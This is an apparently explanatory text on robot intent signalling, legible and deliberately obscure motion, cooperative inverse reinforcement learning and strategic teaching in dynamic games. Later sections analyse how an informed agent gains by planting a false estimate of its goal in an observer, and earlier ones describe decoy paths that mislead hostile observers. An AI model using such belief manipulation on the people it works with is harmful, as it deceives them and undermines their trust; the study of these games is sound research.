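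A robot could also tell people what it will do next instead of showing them through its actions. In *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026) compared these options on a four-legged robot. They made 78 short videos of it turning, setting off, passing a pedestrian or meeting one at a crossing. Each of 210 people watched ten of the videos and, for each one, picked the robot's next action from six answers.

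| Signal | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None | about 14% |
| Body motion, such as leaning or crouching | about 44% |
| Lights | about 58% |
| Speech | about 82% |
| Text on the robot | about 88% |

Without a signal, people did no better than chance. Body motion tripled their accuracy but left them slightly less confident (4.2 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.7 with no signal), so they were often right but unsure. Combining signals that agreed did not make people more accurate than speech or text alone. The study provides little evidence about legible paths in the formula's sense, because the robot's route was the same whatever the signal and nobody had optimised the postures. Online videos also favour text and speech, which noise, distance and language differences can make harder to understand in a street. Even so, exaggerated motion is a poor substitute for announcing the goal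 when a robot can do so and people have reason to believe it.

A person who shares control of a machine with a robot can directly use the information in the robot's movements. In shared autonomy, a person who has difficulty moving steers a robot arm with a joystick, while the robot infers which object the person wants and helps. The person cannot see what the robot has inferred, and may keep steering long after it has inferred correctly. In *Legible Shared Autonomy*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) have the robot show its guess by choosing the action that maximises λL + Q. Q rewards closeness to the inferred object. L is the logarithm of the ratio between how likely the action would be from someone heading for that object and how likely it would be from someone heading for the most easily confused alternative.

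In a screen-based version with two targets close together, 20 people had to say halfway through which target the robot had inferred. They were right in 54% of trials at λ = 0, which is close to chance, 96% at λ = 5, and 99% at λ = 10. Some participants found the robot too assertive at λ = 10. With a real robot arm, 15 people used 27% less joystick effort when the robot moved legibly, but the average reach took 11.1 seconds instead of 9.9. Liu and colleagues did not test a robot that is confident about the wrong target. Legible motion would expose the mistake sooner, but the robot also takes more control when it is confident, which could make the mistake harder to correct.

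### Clear to one observer and obscure to another

Legible motion is usually planned for a single observer. Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa point out in *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization* that earlier algorithms assumed this observer was omniscient, whereas a real person sees the motion from one particular place. It may also be useful for a robot's motion to be hard to read. In *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025) trained a motion generator whose input sets the desired legibility, from −1 for the most ambiguous path, through 0 for the predictable path, to 1 for the clearest. The generator worked in simulated reaching tasks, without human viewers.

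Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, put friendly and hostile observers in the same scene. Each observer sees only part of the area and has a weight M between −1 and 1, which is negative if the observer is hostile. The aim is a path that maximises

Σ M × Legibility (friendly observers) + Σ |M| × (1 − Legibility) (hostile observers)

with each observer's legibility computed only from the stretch of path that it sees. If a friend and an enemy have weights of 1 and −1 and see exactly the same stretch, the two terms always add up to 1, and no path is better than any other. The model gives all observers the same way of drawing conclusions, so the robot can treat them differently only by choosing where to show itself.

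To deal with a hostile observer, their planner can send the robot toward a decoy goal while the observer is looking, or keep it out of sight. In one scene, a friendly and a hostile observer watched overlapping areas in front of the goals. The direct path had a legibility of 0.438 for both. The decoy method gave 0.539 for the friendly observer and 0.294 for the hostile one, while avoiding the hostile observer's area entirely gave 0.540 and 0. The 0 is a convention, since an observer who sees nothing can still guess, but avoidance was clearly the better method in this scene.

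The decoy path worked less well when the enemy could see everything the friend could. The objective weighted the friend four times as heavily as the enemy, but the decoy path reduced legibility for both, from 0.431 to 0.390 for the friend and from 0.442 to 0.400 for the enemy. The planned path therefore scored 0.54 on the stated objective, compared with 0.57 for the direct path. The planner did worse than a straight line because it optimises a related score, which rewards the enemy's belief in the decoy. Yammanuru and colleagues worked entirely in simulation, with stationary observers that never change how they interpret motion. They note that a hostile observer might learn to recognise the trick after seeing it repeatedly.

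### Teaching a partner who shares the goal

In legible motion, the observer's understanding is the goal, subject to a limit on cost. The older field of optimal teaching similarly looks for the examples that train a learner most efficiently. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), by contrast, the informed player has a reason to teach only because an observer that understands the parameter θ earns more reward for both players. The informed player is a human, the observer is a robot, and both receive the same reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), which depends on the physical state s, both players' actions and θ. The starting state and θ are drawn from a distribution that both players know, but only the human sees θ. At every step both players see the state, act, collect the reward and see what the other did.

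The name comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour. Standard versions assume that the behaviour is optimal or nearly optimal for someone acting alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this "demonstration by expert", and it corresponds to passive play. They show that it is generally not the best joint strategy for a human and a robot.

Because θ is the only private information, finding the best pair of policies reduces to a problem with one decision-maker. General team problems, in which each member has private information, are far beyond practical computation. The single decision-maker is an imagined coordinator who sees everything that both players see, but not θ. Before each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule that assigns an action to every possible θ. The human applies the rule to the true θ. The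 coordinator sees the resulting action, works out which values of θ could have led to it, and updates its belief by Bayes' rule. The robot holds the same belief because it has seen the same things and knows the same rule.

The coordinator faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model of a single agent that acts without seeing the full state. The POMDP's hidden state is the pair (s, θ), so the number of hidden states is the number of physical states times the number of possible values of θ. There is therefore an optimal pair of policies in which the robot's action depends only on the current physical state and the robot's belief about θ, while the human's action depends on these and on θ itself.

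The reduced problem can still be large. With three actions and ten possible values of θ, the coordinator has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 rules to choose from at each step. The reduction also assumes that the human and robot agree on their policies before the human learns θ, which real people and machines can rarely do. Li and colleagues don't need this agreement, because their observers follow a fixed update rule.

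### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate teaching with a game in which a human and a robot each take one turn making office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers all values of θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The human goes first and makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Both want to maximize the total value.

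A human who ignores the robot makes two paperclips whenever θ is above ½, because two paperclips are worth 2θ and one of each item is worth 1. If the robot expects this behaviour and sees two paperclips, it concludes that θ is between ½ and 1. Its best reply depends only on the mean of its belief, as B's did in the two-move game. The mean is ¾, so the robot expects 90 paperclips to be worth 67.5 and 50 of each to be worth 50, and it makes 90 paperclips. If it sees one of each, it concludes that θ is ½ and makes 50 of each.

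Knowing this, the human compares two totals. Two paperclips lead to 2θ + 90θ = 92θ, and one of each leads to 1 + 50 = 51. The second is larger whenever θ is below 51/92, or about 0.554. A human with θ between ½ and 51/92 therefore makes one of each, although two paperclips would be worth more at that moment. For θ = 0.52:

| Human makes | Value of the human's items | Value of the robot's items | Total |
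|---|---|---|---|
| Two paperclips | 1.04 | 46.80 | 47.84 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50.00 | 51.00 |

The human gives up 0.04 and gains 3.20. The same holds for staples by symmetry, so the human makes one of each for any θ from 41/92 to 51/92.

Even if the robot realises that the human is doing this, its best replies stay the same. When it sees one of each, it now believes that θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, but the mean is still ½. When it sees two paperclips, the mean rises from 0.75 to about 0.78. The human's best replies don't change either, so the two policies form an equilibrium. Exaggerated motion is less stable because an observer who knew about the exaggeration would discount it.

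Teaching raises the expected total over all values of θ only slightly, from 69.00 to 69.27, and a robot that knew θ from the start would bring it only to 69.28. Teaching helps only when the human is nearly indifferent, which is true of about one human in nine. Otherwise, the human's natural action already leads the robot to the right choice.

In the two-move game, A had a reason to exaggerate only because B learned slowly. Here, the human has a reason to teach because three possible actions are too few to identify every value of θ. The human has to use them to distinguish the cases that matter for the robot's choice.

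### Demonstrations that cover more ground

For larger problems, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use an approximation. The reward is a weighted sum of features of the places a path visits, with θ as the weights. If φ(τ) stands for the feature totals along a path τ, and φ_θ for the totals that the robot would expect to see on average from a human with that θ, the human picks the path that maximises

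φ(τ)ᵀθ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

The first term is the reward along the path. The second penalizes giving the robot a misleading sample, and η sets the balance between them.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the rule in a simulated grid world. The human steers for the first half of the game while the robot watches, and the robot then starts from a random position and steers alone. A human who maximises reward goes straight to the best spot and stays there, which shows the robot little besides where that spot is. A human following the approximate rule visits both good areas, as the teacher did in the earlier work on robot planning. The researchers drew 500 sets of weights at random, with either 3 or 10 features, and tried both kinds of demonstration on each. The instructive demonstrations did better on all three measures, including regret, the reward that the robot loses through its wrong estimate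 of θ. Every comparison had an F statistic above 962 with p < 0.0001, so the differences are almost certainly real, but these figures don't measure how large they are. The gap on the other two measures, which compare the estimated reward with the true one, was wider with 3 features than with 10.

Results also depended on how rational the robot expected the human to be. If it expected random behaviour, it learned nothing. If it expected perfect behaviour, many values of θ led to the same best path, so the human could not show which one was true. Regret was lowest between these extremes. The experiment shows that a simulated teacher can exploit a known learning rule, but no people took part, so it remains unclear whether human users would do the same. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect experienced users to teach this way, and warn designers not to assume expert demonstrations.

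### Partners with interests of their own

In models of legible motion, the observer has no stake in the outcome, even when the observer is a person walking towards the robot. Goyal and colleagues' planner predicted that walkers would keep their current velocity, so it did not plan for their reactions to its signal. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the partner acts, learns and affects the result, but has the same objective as the informed player. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast this with principal–agent problems in economics, where the parties, such as an employer and an employee, have their own objectives. Drivers at a merge also have their own objectives, and Li and colleagues' general-sum formulation covers them.

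When the players' interests differ, the informed player may no longer want the observer to understand its intent. Suppose the office robot values staples at θ and paperclips at 1 − θ, the reverse of the human, and still assumes that the human's choice reflects their true preferences. A human with θ = 0.9 who makes two paperclips gets 90 staples from the robot, for a total value of 10.8. The same human would appear indifferent by making one of each, and would get a total of 51.

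## Weighing task cost against the observers' error

In the office game, the human weighs a small loss on their own items against a larger gain from the robot's items. Li and colleagues formulate this tradeoff for games that last many steps and have continuous states, actions and goals.

### The optimisation problem

With one informed player (superscript 1) and one observer (superscript 2), the informed player chooses its actions to minimise

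Σₜ [ρ₁ c¹(xₜ, uₜ¹, uₜ²; θ) + ρ₂ ‖θ̂ₜ − θ‖²]

subject to three conditions at every step:

- xₜ₊₁ = fₜ(xₜ, uₜ¹, uₜ²)
- θ̂ₜ₊₁ = gₜ(θ̂ₜ, xₜ, uₜ¹)
- uₜ² = πₜ²(xₜ; θ̂ₜ)

The first term of the sum is the task cost, which includes effort, distance from the target, near-collisions and any other penalties in the game. The second is the demonstration cost, a penalty for every step at which the observer is wrong about θ. Here it is a squared distance, but the method allows other penalties. The weights ρ₁ and ρ₂ set the balance between the two costs. Only their ratio affects the choice of action, since doubling both weights doubles the total for every action.

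The first condition describes the physical dynamics. The second is the observer's update rule, such as the gradient rule or the Gaussian rule. The third gives the observer's response, which is the complete-information equilibrium policy for the game where θ equals the current estimate. Each additional observer adds its own update rule and response.

At ρ₂ = 0, the informed player has no direct interest in what the observer thinks. The observer's estimate still matters because it determines the observer's next action, which usually changes the task cost. At ρ₁ = 0, the informed player cares only about being understood. Unlike the legible robot hand, it still doesn't exaggerate without limit, because its observer treats the size of an action as evidence about the size of θ. Too much exaggeration pushes the estimate past the true value, and the penalty rises again.

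### The estimate as part of the state

Only the informed player makes free choices under these conditions, because the observer's response and learning both follow fixed formulas that the informed player knows. The informed player can therefore treat the pair (x, θ̂) as the state of a larger system. Its action and the current pair determine the next pair, so the apparent game is an ordinary control problem, in which a single decision-maker steers a system at the lowest total cost.

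In a linear-quadratic game, the larger system is also linear. Suppose the physical dynamics are xₜ₊₁ = Fxₜ + D¹uₜ¹ + D²uₜ², the observer plays Lₓx + L_θθ̂, and it learns by the gradient rule. Substituting the observer's policy and update rule gives (with u for the informed player's action)

xₜ₊₁ = (F + D²Lₓ)xₜ + D²L_θθ̂ₜ + D¹uₜ

θ̂ₜ₊₁ = (I − αK_θᵀK_θ)θ̂ₜ − αK_θᵀKₓxₜ + αK_θᵀuₜ

The action u appears in both lines, moving the physical state through D¹ and the estimate through αK_θᵀ. One step later, the estimate affects the physical state through D²L_θ. If L_θ is zero, the observer acts the same way whatever it believes, and an informed player with ρ₂ = 0 has no reason to influence its estimate. The two-move game has this property at b = 0.

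Research on training learning algorithms had already treated an estimate as something to steer. Lessard, Zhang and Zhu (2018), in *An Optimal Control Approach to Sequential Machine Teaching*, look for the shortest series of examples that takes a learner from a known starting estimate to a target. The learner uses the gradient rule, with examples in place of actions. The teacher has no other task, so only the number of examples matters. In three test problems, picking the example that brought the estimate closest to the target at each step took 219, 241 and 310 steps, while planning the whole series took 151, 153 and 259. The best series often took a roundabout route to the target, because how far an example can move the estimate depends on where the estimate already is. An informed player that tries only to reduce the observer's error at the next step can waste effort in the same way.

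### Solving the problem in two stages

Li and colleagues' algorithm first solves the complete-information game for every θ, which gives the policies π¹(x; θ) and π²(x; θ). When θ is a target in a linear-quadratic game, the game needs to be solved only once.

The second stage solves the control problem over state and estimate, working backwards from the last step. Let Vₜ(x, θ̂) be the lowest total cost that the informed player can achieve from step t onwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation

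Vₜ(x, θ̂) = min over u of { ρ₁c¹(x, u, π²(x; θ̂); θ) + ρ₂‖θ̂ − θ‖² + Vₜ₊₁(f(x, u, π²(x; θ̂)), g(θ̂, x, u)) }

The braces contain the cost of the present step plus the lowest possible cost of all later steps. In the linear-quadratic case V is quadratic, and an ordinary Riccati equation gives its coefficients. Coupled equations are unnecessary at this stage because only one player is optimising. The resulting policy gives the informed player's action for any combination of state and estimate.

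Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero shows how this differs from ordinary planning:

ρ₁ ∂c¹/∂u + (∂f/∂u)ᵀ ∂V/∂x + (∂g/∂u)ᵀ ∂V/∂θ̂ = 0

A planner that ignored the observer's learning would have only the first two terms, which cover the immediate cost and the effect on the physical state. The third term multiplies how far the action moves the observer's estimate by how much that movement is worth. In *Forecasting and Manipulating the Forecasts of Others*, Babichenko (2026) derives a similar term for games in which several players have private information, and describes it as the shadow price of changing opponents' beliefs. The players' strategies there form a Nash equilibrium, so the shadow price has to be consistent with everyone's behaviour. Li and colleagues avoid this requirement by fixing the observer's behaviour in advance.

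### How much teaching pays for itself

In the two-move game, let b = 1, so that B wants the same v as A. The true θ is 1, B's initial estimate is 0 and the step size is 0.5. After seeing u, B has an estimate of 0.5u and plays v = 0.5u. Let ρ₁ = 1 and apply the demonstration penalty to the updated estimate, which is the only one that A can affect. A then minimises

(u − 1)² + (0.5u − 1)² + ρ₂(0.5u − 1)²

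The first two terms are the task cost. Setting the derivative to zero gives u = (6 + 2ρ₂)/(5 + ρ₂).

| A's aim | A plays u | B's estimate | Task cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive play | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Task only (ρ₂ = 0) | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.20 |
| Task and demonstration (ρ₂ = 5/3) | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| Task and demonstration (ρ₂ = 3) | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.3125 |
| Demonstration only | 2 | 1 | 1 |

A small amount of teaching lowers A's task cost. At u = 1, A's own move is exactly on target, so a slight exaggeration adds almost nothing to the task cost, while B's move immediately gets closer to where A wants it. Beyond u = 1.2, further exaggeration raises the task cost, though it remains no higher than under passive play up to u = 1.4. Above that, it is higher, and bringing B's estimate all the way to the truth makes it four times as high as under passive play.

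Setting ρ₂ = 0 already produces all the teaching that reduces the task cost, but a designer might set it higher because the game may leave out some of the benefits of teaching. Suppose B repeats its move four times using the same estimate, and each repetition adds to A's task cost. The task cost is then (u − 1)² + 4(0.5u − 1)², which is what A minimises at ρ₂ = 3. So a positive ρ₂ can account for later encounters that the game omits. But the designer has to choose its value by hand, as with the information bonus of Sadigh and colleagues, and a ratio that works for one task means little for another with different units.

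The best amount of exaggeration also depends on how fast B learns. With step size α and ρ₂ = 0, A's best action is (1 + α)/(1 + α²), which reduces the task cost by a fraction α²/(1 + α²) compared with passive play. At α = 1, B learns the truth from an honest action, so A plays 1 and there is no cost left to reduce. At α = 0.1, A plays about 1.09 and reduces the cost by only 1%, because B hardly responds. A exaggerates most at α of about 0.41, when it plays 1.21.

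When A has several moves, it also has to decide when to exaggerate. Suppose A moves twice before B does, paying (u − 1)² each time, and ρ₂ is 0. Let e be B's remaining error, 1 − θ̂. If A plays 1 + d, the error becomes 0.5(e − d). Once A has finished, B's move costs A e². Working backwards, the cost before the second move is

V(e) = min over d of { d² + 0.25(e − d)² }

The best d is 0.2e, which gives V(e) = 0.2e². Solving the first move the same way with this value gives d = 0.048e and a total cost of 0.048e². Starting from an error of 1, A plays 1.048 and then 1.095, for a total cost of 0.048, compared with 0.0625 for passive play.

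A exaggerates more on the second move because the gradient rule gives the latest action the most weight, and the estimate matters only when B acts at the end. If B acted after every move, or if ρ₂ penalised error in the estimate at every step, A would have more reason to exaggerate early. The legible motion score favours early exaggeration through its weight T − t.

### Games that are not linear-quadratic

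For nonlinear games, Li and colleagues keep both stages but solve each by repeated approximation. For the first stage, they use the method of Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, and for the second, its single-player counterpart, the iterative linear-quadratic regulator. The observer's estimate can also be a Gaussian belief, and the planner can then penalise the distance between its mean and the true θ. Li and colleagues suggest that deep reinforcement learning could replace either stage.

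The second stage adds little computation. For N players and n state variables, each round of approximation in the first stage takes on the order of N³n³ operations, according to Fridovich-Keil and colleagues. The operation count for the single-player method grows with the cube of the number of variables, which now includes the estimates. The pot-lifting task has four physical variables and one estimate, so the cube rises only from 64 to 125.

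The first stage is harder than before because the policies are no longer linear in θ. A solution for one goal doesn't give the solutions for the others, so the planner has to solve a separate game for each goal it considers. The solutions may also not be equilibria of the original game, as discussed earlier. This causes no inconsistency within the model, because the informed player and the observer use the same approximate policies. But a real observer would have its own expectations, and the informed player would be planning for the wrong ones.

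Knowing how another player learns doesn't always make planning easy. Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis (2024), in *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners*, study repeated games in which each player has a finite list of actions and one player, the optimiser, knows the other's payoffs and learning algorithm. In a zero-sum game against a learner that gradually shifts towards actions that would have paid well so far, the optimiser's best plan in continuous time is to play the same mixture of actions throughout, and an efficient algorithm finds that mixture. For general-sum games, they consider a learner that always picks the action that would have done best against the history of play. They prove that unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can get within every chosen percentage of the optimiser's best total payoff in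 a time that grows polynomially with the size of the game and the precision required.

The problem is difficult because a tiny change in the history can make the learner switch to a different action, so the optimiser has to search through sequences of switches. In the linear-quadratic game, the observer's action changes in proportion to the change in the estimate, and the total cost has a single lowest point. Nonlinear games can resemble either case. The proof of the negative result relies on distinguishing a total of T from a total of T − 1 over T rounds, so an efficient method might still achieve nearly the full total in a long game.

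### Two arms and a pot

Li and colleagues tested the balance between the two costs on the simulated robot arms described earlier. θ is the position, along one axis, of the pot's right-hand handle, which is the red arm's target. Each arm controls the velocity of its gripper in two dimensions. The red arm's task cost penalises distance from its handle, closeness to the other arm, and speed.

The main comparison varied the ratio ρ₂/ρ₁. As the ratio rose, the red arm swung further towards the right-hand handle than its own reach required, and the silver arm's estimate approached the truth faster. The silver arm then took a more direct path to its own handle. At a ratio of 100, the arms moved much as they would have with complete information. The optimisation produced the exaggerated swing without anyone programming it, just as optimisation produces u = 1.5 in the two-move game.

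Mathematically, raising ρ₂/ρ₁ can never increase the best plan's total demonstration cost or reduce its task cost. Some improvement in the estimates was therefore to be expected, and the experiment mainly shows how large it is and what the motion looks like. The faster learning at low ratios is more informative, because it suggests that teaching the silver arm also helped with the lift. This doesn't happen in every game, as the furniture-moving experiment of Li and colleagues shows.

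The method computed actions within 0.1 seconds, which is fast enough for an arm to replan as it moves. Li and colleagues also tried it on hardware. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues reported that the game solver alone updated its solution in less than 50 milliseconds in a collision-avoidance test on hardware.

### A pilot whose target moves

The second experiment uses a lunar lander that a human pilot and an autopilot control together. The pilot controls horizontal thrust and wants to land at a point θ on the horizontal axis. The autopilot controls both horizontal and vertical thrust, and tries to avoid a crash and save fuel. It doesn't know θ and learns it by the gradient rule. Li and colleagues leave out the lander's rotation, which makes the game linear-quadratic.

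One comparison used ρ₁ = 1 and ρ₂ = 0 with a range of targets. Regret is the difference between a player's cost in the experiment and its cost under complete information. The pilot had lower regret with the new method than under passive play. If the autopilot learns as the pilot expects, the new method could not have given the pilot higher regret, because passive play is one of the plans the pilot could have chosen.

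The autopilot's regret also fell, although the method doesn't guarantee this, because the pilot's problem doesn't include the autopilot's costs. Li and colleagues suggest it fell because the players' interests are close in this game and the autopilot's costs depend heavily on where the pilot wants to go. The same thing happens in the two-move game at b = 1, where B's cost, (v − 1)², falls from 0.25 under passive play to 0.16 when A exaggerates for its own benefit.

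In a further test, the pilot's target is 25 until step 20 and 50 from then on, with ρ₁ = 1 and ρ₂ = 4. An autopilot that has correctly learned the first target is then wrong by 25, and the demonstration cost rises from 0 to 4 × 25² = 2,500 per step. This gives the pilot a strong reason to show the new target, though it may have had no reason to demonstrate anything just before the change. Li and colleagues report that their method can still balance the task against the autopilot's error when the goal changes during play.

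The gradient rule makes this easier because the observer responds to a prediction error at step 20 as strongly as it did at the start. With the numbers from the earlier example, passive play would halve the error with each action and bring it from 25 to below 1 in five steps. After 20 actions, an observer with the Gaussian rule from the same example would be so confident that its next gain would be 1/22, and it would need 21 more actions to get halfway to the new target. To correct such an observer in a single step, the pilot would have to exaggerate about 22-fold. A designer who expects goals to change would do better to use a rule that keeps the observer from becoming so confident, for example by adding some variance back at each step, as Le Cleac'h and colleagues do.

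### When the informed player is wrong about the observer

The pilot in the lander simulations knows the autopilot's update rule and initial estimate, and can therefore calculate every later estimate from the actions and states so far. The experiments show what an informed player can achieve with this knowledge, but they provide little evidence about how it would do against an observer that learns differently.

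In the two-move game, suppose A assumes that B's step size is 0.5 and plays 1.2, but the step size is actually 1. B then concludes that θ is 1.2 and plays v = 1.2, so A's cost is 0.08, compared with zero under passive play. If B's step size is instead 0.25, A's cost is 0.53, slightly less than the 0.56 under passive play. Exaggerating to 1.2 beats passive play as long as B's true step size is between about 0.11 and 0.79. Stronger demonstration is riskier. If A plays u = 1.5, the action for ρ₂ = 3, and B's step size is 1, A's cost is 0.5.

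A mistake about B's initial estimate has a similar effect. At ρ₂ = 0, A's best action is θ + 0.2(θ − θ̂), where θ̂ is B's initial estimate, so A exaggerates only to correct an error. If A thinks that B starts from 0 but B already knows that θ is 1, A plays 1.2 and shifts B's estimate to 1.1. A incurs a cost of 0.05, although B's estimate needed no correction.

Li and colleagues acknowledge both assumptions. They argue that a shared initial estimate can be reasonable when the setting creates strong expectations, as at a four-way intersection where everyone knows which manoeuvres are likely. An informed player may also be able to limit the damage from a wrong model by replanning at every step, before the error builds up.

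Planning again helps more when the informed player uses the observer's actions to check what the observer believes. Suppose the two-move game repeats, with B keeping its estimate from one round to the next and A planning one round at a time. A again assumes a step size of 0.5 when the true value is 1. If A calculates B's estimate from the wrong rule, it keeps exaggerating to correct an error that no longer exists, and B's estimates are 1.2, 1.08 and 1.03. If A instead works out the estimate from B's move, it sees after the first round that B has overshot and understates its next action, and B's estimates are 1.2, 0.96 and 1.01. Neither method prevents the first overshoot, which matters in tasks such as merging onto a motorway, where the driver may not get a second round.

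Working out what another player believes is simple in this example because v equals the estimate. *Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives* describes a case where it can go wrong. Two cars are stuck side by side because each driver is wrong about which lane the other wants. Someone watching might conclude that both drivers want to stay in their lanes. To explain the deadlock correctly, the watcher has to infer each driver's goal and each driver's estimate of the other's goal. This problem can have several local solutions even in linear-quadratic games, so a search that improves its answer step by step may stop at the wrong one. An informed player has an easier job because it already knows the observers' cost functions, but it can't learn anything about an estimate that doesn't affect the observer's actions.

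The informed player could also learn the update rule itself, which Li and colleagues leave to future work. Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023) had already done something similar with people in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*. Their robot also treats the learner's internal model as part of the state, but it uses a neural network to fit the learning rule to recordings of people as they learn. The people are learning how a robot arm responds to their commands, rather than a hidden goal.

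Twelve people provided the recordings, and ten others took part in the test. They steered the arm around four points on a table by pointing a finger at a webcam, while software made the arm drift to one side. In one condition, the robot mixed its own commands equally with the person's to teach them about the drift, which it exaggerated at first. Participants' commands were closer to the best possible ones in this condition than when they learned alone (p = 0.001). However, they did not report improving faster or understanding the arm better. Tian and colleagues suggest that about a minute per attempt was too short for them to notice.

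In a related simulation, the robot had no reward for teaching, which corresponds to ρ₂ = 0. Its objective was to get a simulated person to put an object in the one tray with enough room, while intervening little. A robot that accounted for the person's ability to change their mind pushed harder at the start and had less to do later. A robot that treated the person's goal as fixed pushed too weakly to change it, and eventually stopped pushing and followed the person's commands.

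The study shows that a robot doesn't need to know a person's exact learning rule in advance to teach them something useful. But the robot used one average model for everybody, and all the participants were young adults with technical backgrounds. Tian and colleagues warn that the network may do badly with people unlike those in its training data. The network may also encode some other habit, such as short-sighted planning, as part of how people learn, and the robot could then influence them in unintended ways. *Peer-Aware Cost Estimation in Nonlinear General-Sum Dynamic Games for Mutual Learning* considers the harder case in which both players are learning and each must model how the other learns.

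## How an informed player can gain from a false estimate

In most of the examples so far, the observer has started with a wrong estimate of θ, and the informed player has gained by correcting it. But an informed player with ρ₂ = 0 cares only about what the observers do, and it may prefer how they act when they are mistaken about its goal.

### Beating the complete-information game

Li and colleagues prove a result about this case, which they label "Strategic Teaching" (Proposition 2 in their paper). It compares two costs for the informed player. One is its cost in the complete-information game. The other is the lowest task cost that it can reach by planning around the observer's learning, with ρ₁ = 1 and ρ₂ = 0. The planned cost is never higher than the complete-information cost, and it is strictly lower under three conditions:

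- The observer's update rule is linear.
- Each player's cost is convex (bowl-shaped) in the state and the actions.
- At some step before the last, the gradient of the informed player's remaining cost with respect to its remaining actions is not zero on the equilibrium path. In other words, some small change to those actions would lower the cost.

The informed player can always copy its actions from the complete-information game. If the observer then responds as it would in that game, the cost is the same, so the best plan can't have a higher cost. If the gradient of the cost is not zero, a small step against it lowers the cost.

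This argument holds only if the observer starts with the correct estimate. Its predictions are then right at every step, so its estimate stays at θ and it responds as it would with complete information. An observer that starts with a wrong estimate responds differently to the same actions, so the informed player cannot reproduce the complete-information path by taking those actions, and can do worse than with complete information. In the two-move game with b = 1, θ = 1 and B's estimate starting at 0, A's lowest task cost was 0.20, compared with 0 if B had known θ.

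If the gradient of the informed player's cost is nonzero, some small change to the equilibrium path lowers that cost, whether or not it is convex. In a linear-quadratic game, convexity also guarantees that if the gradient is zero at every step, the equilibrium path is already the best plan.

### Where the gain comes from

In the complete-information equilibrium, the informed player's policy is its best reply to the observer's policy. A small change in an action affects the immediate cost, and it affects future costs through the later states and the observer's reactions to them. These two effects are the first two terms of the optimality condition in the previous section. They cancel to first order, since otherwise the policy would not be a best reply. Only the third term remains, the effect of the action on the observer's estimate.

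The observer's estimate starts at the true value θ, so any change makes it false. The strict gain in Proposition 2 therefore comes entirely from the observer becoming mistaken, which makes the result about strategic influence. Li and colleagues describe the informed player as "strategically demonstrating its intent", but the observer already knows θ.

Economists had found a similar pattern in games without hidden goals. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, consider players whose aims differ a little from their real payoffs, for example because they are slightly altruistic, spiteful or overconfident. A small distortion moves a player only slightly away from its best action, which barely lowers its payoff. It also changes what the player's opponents do, and in almost every game with continuous actions this affects the player's payoff much more. Some distortion,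 in one direction or the other, therefore raises the player's payoff. For the same reason, a player can gain by hiring a delegate with different preferences to play for it.

In their main model, however, the opponents can see the distorted preferences and correctly predict what the player will do, so the gain comes from commitment. In the two-move game, A gets nothing from commitment, because when B knows θ, it plays bθ whatever A has done, so A can gain only by changing what B believes.

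### Making a correct estimate false

Let b be ½ in the two-move game, so that B wants to go only half as far as A would like. The true θ is 1, B's initial estimate is also 1, and the step size is 0.5. If A plays u, B's estimate becomes 1 + 0.5(u − 1), and B plays half of that. A minimises

(u − 1)² + (0.25(u − 1) − 0.5)²

A's cost is lowest at u = 19/17, or about 1.118. B's estimate rises to 1.059, and B plays 0.529 instead of 0.5. A's cost falls from 0.25 to 0.235, while B's rises from 0 to about 0.0009.

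A would like B to play 1, and B would do so if it believed that θ was 2. To bring B's estimate to 2, A would have to play 3, which would add 4 to A's cost. A smaller exaggeration can lower A's total cost. Playing 1.01 instead of 1 adds 0.0001 to A's cost from its own move but reduces its cost from B's move by about 0.0025.

For other values of b and α, A's best action is θ + αb(1 − b)θ/(1 + α²b²), and its cost is (1 − b)²θ²/(1 + α²b²). With θ = 1 and α = 0.5:

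| b | A plays u | B's estimate | A pays | A pays with complete information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ¾ | 1.082 | 1.041 | 0.055 | 0.0625 |
| ½ | 1.118 | 1.059 | 0.235 | 0.25 |
| ¼ | 1.092 | 1.046 | 0.554 | 0.5625 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The gain is zero at both ends of the table. At b = 1, B already does exactly what A wants when its estimate is correct, so a small error has no first-order benefit. At b = 0, A wants to change B's move, but that move doesn't depend on B's estimate. A false estimate helps A only if the players disagree and B's move depends on its estimate of θ.

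Fast learning doesn't protect B here. In the earlier case, where B started out wrong and b was 1, a step size of 1 left A with nothing to gain by exaggerating, since B could infer θ from an honest action. Now B starts out right and b is ½, and the same step size makes B easier to mislead. B would infer the goal perfectly if A played passively, but A plays 1.2 instead. B believes this action completely, and A's cost falls to 0.20.

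B may also never discover that its estimate is wrong. Suppose the game repeats for many rounds and B carries its estimate from each round to the next. If A always plays the same u, B's estimate settles at u, and A's cost per round approaches (u − 1)² + (0.5u − 1)². This is lowest at u = 1.2, where A's cost is 0.20 per round and B's is 0.01. B then correctly predicts that A will play 1.2 every round, so it has no prediction error that would lead it to correct its estimate.

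A would get the same long-run result by telling its own software that its goal was 1.2 and letting the software play passively. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (2021) studies a similar situation, in which users report their payoffs to their own learning agents and the agents then play each other many times. In one class of games with opposing interests, average play approaches the Nash equilibrium of the game as the users declared it. A user can gain by misreporting even though the other agent never sees the report, because the false report changes how the user's own agent plays and the other agent adapts in a way that benefits the user.

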